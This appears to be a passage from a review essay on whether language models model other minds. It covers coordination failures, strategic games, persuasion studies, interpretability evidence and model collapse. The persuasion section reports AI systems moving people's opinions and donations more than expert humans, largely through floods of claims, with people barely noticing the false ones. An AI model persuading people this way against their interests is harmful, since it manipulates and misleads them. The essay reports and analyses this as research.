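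Juneja and colleagues attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to poor coordination over who knew what. In one failure, an agent sent the number of the correct cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong cabinet. In another, the only agent that knew which table to use began by messaging a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could. Agents also kept asking partners to work in rooms they weren't allowed to enter. The agents in the July 2026 incident were better at finding out who needed what, but they could each send dozens of messages and correct their mistakes.

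### Outplaying and persuading people

Models can also use predictions about others to compete with them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play 150 rounds of an "inspection game". The player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employee did better by working when the employer inspected and by shirking when it didn't. The employer was a program that accounted for how its own choices would affect the player's expectations.

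Some models also played a version in which they first had to predict the employer's choice, and the best reply to that prediction became their move.

| Model | Average payoff | Payoff when predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
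| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | – |

GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4.1 that predicted first did about as well as people, and the others did worse. Gemini and DeepSeek also earned much more when they predicted first, even though their predictions were no better than a coin toss. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so these two may have benefited mainly from becoming harder to exploit. Higher earnings after predicting are therefore not enough to show that a model could already predict the employer and only needed a reminder.

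In a version of rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the opponent reasoned. GPT-5 adjusted to each type of opponent and did better than people. This is good evidence that a model can adapt to another player without being asked what that player believes, at least when it has a clear record of every past move. But all the opponents were programs, and the players had nothing to gain by cooperating with them.

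*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI could change people's minds. In the first, people rated how far they agreed with a political position, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had time to prepare. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

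The researchers then let the debaters study the AI and practise against it, which left a gap of 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters', the gap disappeared. The AI normally made about 37 factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 under these limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

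In the last experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised 6.6p more per person and the AI 21.3p more. In the political experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

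This shows that an AI can influence people very effectively, but it is weak evidence that the AI understands them. A system that quickly gave everyone the same long list of claims might have done nearly as well. The result is also not evidence of cooperation, which requires an outcome that both sides prefer. The researchers chose the positions, and the AI argued for them whether or not they were good for the person it was talking to. An AI that cared only about paperclips could use the same ability to persuade. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had made things up.

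### Mind modelling or learned regularity?

Cuzzolin (2026) reports in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that most authors are sceptical that language models have theory of mind. On the sceptical view, models have learned which words usually follow which kinds of story. The transparent bag example supports this view. So does a finding by Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), described by van Duijn and colleagues, that models' internal representations of what others believe, unlike their representations of the truth, change with irrelevant details of the prompt.

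The mechanism Prakash and colleagues found isn't specific to minds. A model could use the same labels to remember which shelf in a warehouse holds which box. This isn't a strong reason to deny that the model represents minds, because people may also use general memory to keep track of who knows what, and psychologists still disagree about whether people understand each other mainly by applying a theory or by imagining themselves in the other's place. If a model stores what Carla believes separately from what Bob believes, and uses this to predict what each will say, it is modelling their minds in a modest sense. It is still unclear how well it does this outside simple stories.

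Experiments on maps and board games suggest why the answer may vary. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. Another network learned from taxi journeys in Manhattan and could predict the next turn almost perfectly. But it failed when researchers introduced unusual detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained many impossible roads.

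This is probably because taxi drivers take sensible routes, so their journeys leave out much of what a complete map would need. The same contrast appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed tests of whether its internal model of the game was consistent, while one trained on human championship games did not.

Human writing has a similar bias, since people write about what they find worth describing. They are more likely to write about a woman misled by the label on a bag than about one who can see through the bag that it holds popcorn. Models may therefore have a good grasp of familiar misunderstandings and a patchy one of ordinary situations that people rarely describe. If so, models could be modelling minds in some cases and relying on learned regularities in others.

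Paired stories would help to separate them. The two stories in each pair would differ in one detail that changes what a character believes, such as whether Priya's brother rang her, and the model would have to answer correctly on both. The settings should be as unfamiliar as possible. Cuzzolin argues that theory of mind should be most useful in rare situations, where there are few examples to learn from.

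Even success on such stories wouldn't show that a model uses others' beliefs when it acts. Van Duijn and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between answering and acting. The model may lack the ability, it may use the ability only when something looks like a theory-of-mind question, or its representations of beliefs may not influence its choice of action. Models do better when asked to predict their opponent first, which seems to favour the second explanation. But Gemini and DeepSeek improved in the inspection game without making good predictions, which weakens that evidence.

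Van Duijn and colleagues consider the decisive experiment to be altering a model's representation of its partner's beliefs while the two play a game. They suggest Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Suppose researchers changed the model's internal activity so that it represented its partner as already knowing which of his cards were red. If the model uses this representation to act, it should stop giving hints about red cards, without anyone asking it what the partner knows. As far as van Duijn and colleagues know, nobody has done this yet.

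### What would remain with less human text?

Future systems may learn less from human writing and more from reinforcement or from text written by other models. The effect of reinforcement probably depends on what the model has already learned. A model trained on human text begins with some ability to track beliefs, and reinforcement need not destroy it. Despite heavy reinforcement training, DeepSeek-R1 handled unclear instructions about as well as people did. Van Duijn and colleagues report that instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and replies, has coincided with more reliable representations of beliefs, but they describe the overall role of this later training as largely unclear.

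Neither finding isolates the effect of reinforcement training. To measure it, researchers could save copies of one model at different stages of reinforcement training on mathematics, then give each copy the same paired stories and probe its internal activity. Solving mathematics problems rarely requires keeping track of what people believe, so the ability might survive unused, or the training might gradually overwrite it.

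A system that learned only by reinforcement would be more like the cooking-game agents, some of which invented signals that no stranger could understand. It could learn human signals if it trained with people, but it would have far less material to learn from. A thousand people each producing 100 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 570 years to produce ten trillion words, roughly the amount a large model can learn from today. The system might need far fewer words to learn about people, but it couldn't draw on text that people had already written.

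Models that learn from the output of other models inherit some of what the earlier ones learned from people, but they may lose the less common cases. This problem is known as model collapse, and van Duijn and colleagues list it among the risks of such training. In the example with the passport, Priya hears about the move in 10% of stories. Suppose each generation of models writes this version 80% as often as the previous generation did. After ten generations it would make up about 1% of the stories. The advantage of tracking Priya's beliefs over assuming that people look where they left things would then fall from about 0.45 bits per story to about 0.07, so training would favour tracking them much less strongly.

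Artificial text can also be better than human text for this purpose, as the random Othello games were. Designers could generate stories that cover every combination of who saw what, including the dull ones that people never write, and a program could check the answers. That would work for Priya and the suitcase, because the program would have a record of whether her brother rang. It would work less well for a host who remarks that it's getting late, because no program can check whether she wants her guests to leave unless somebody has already specified how people use that remark.
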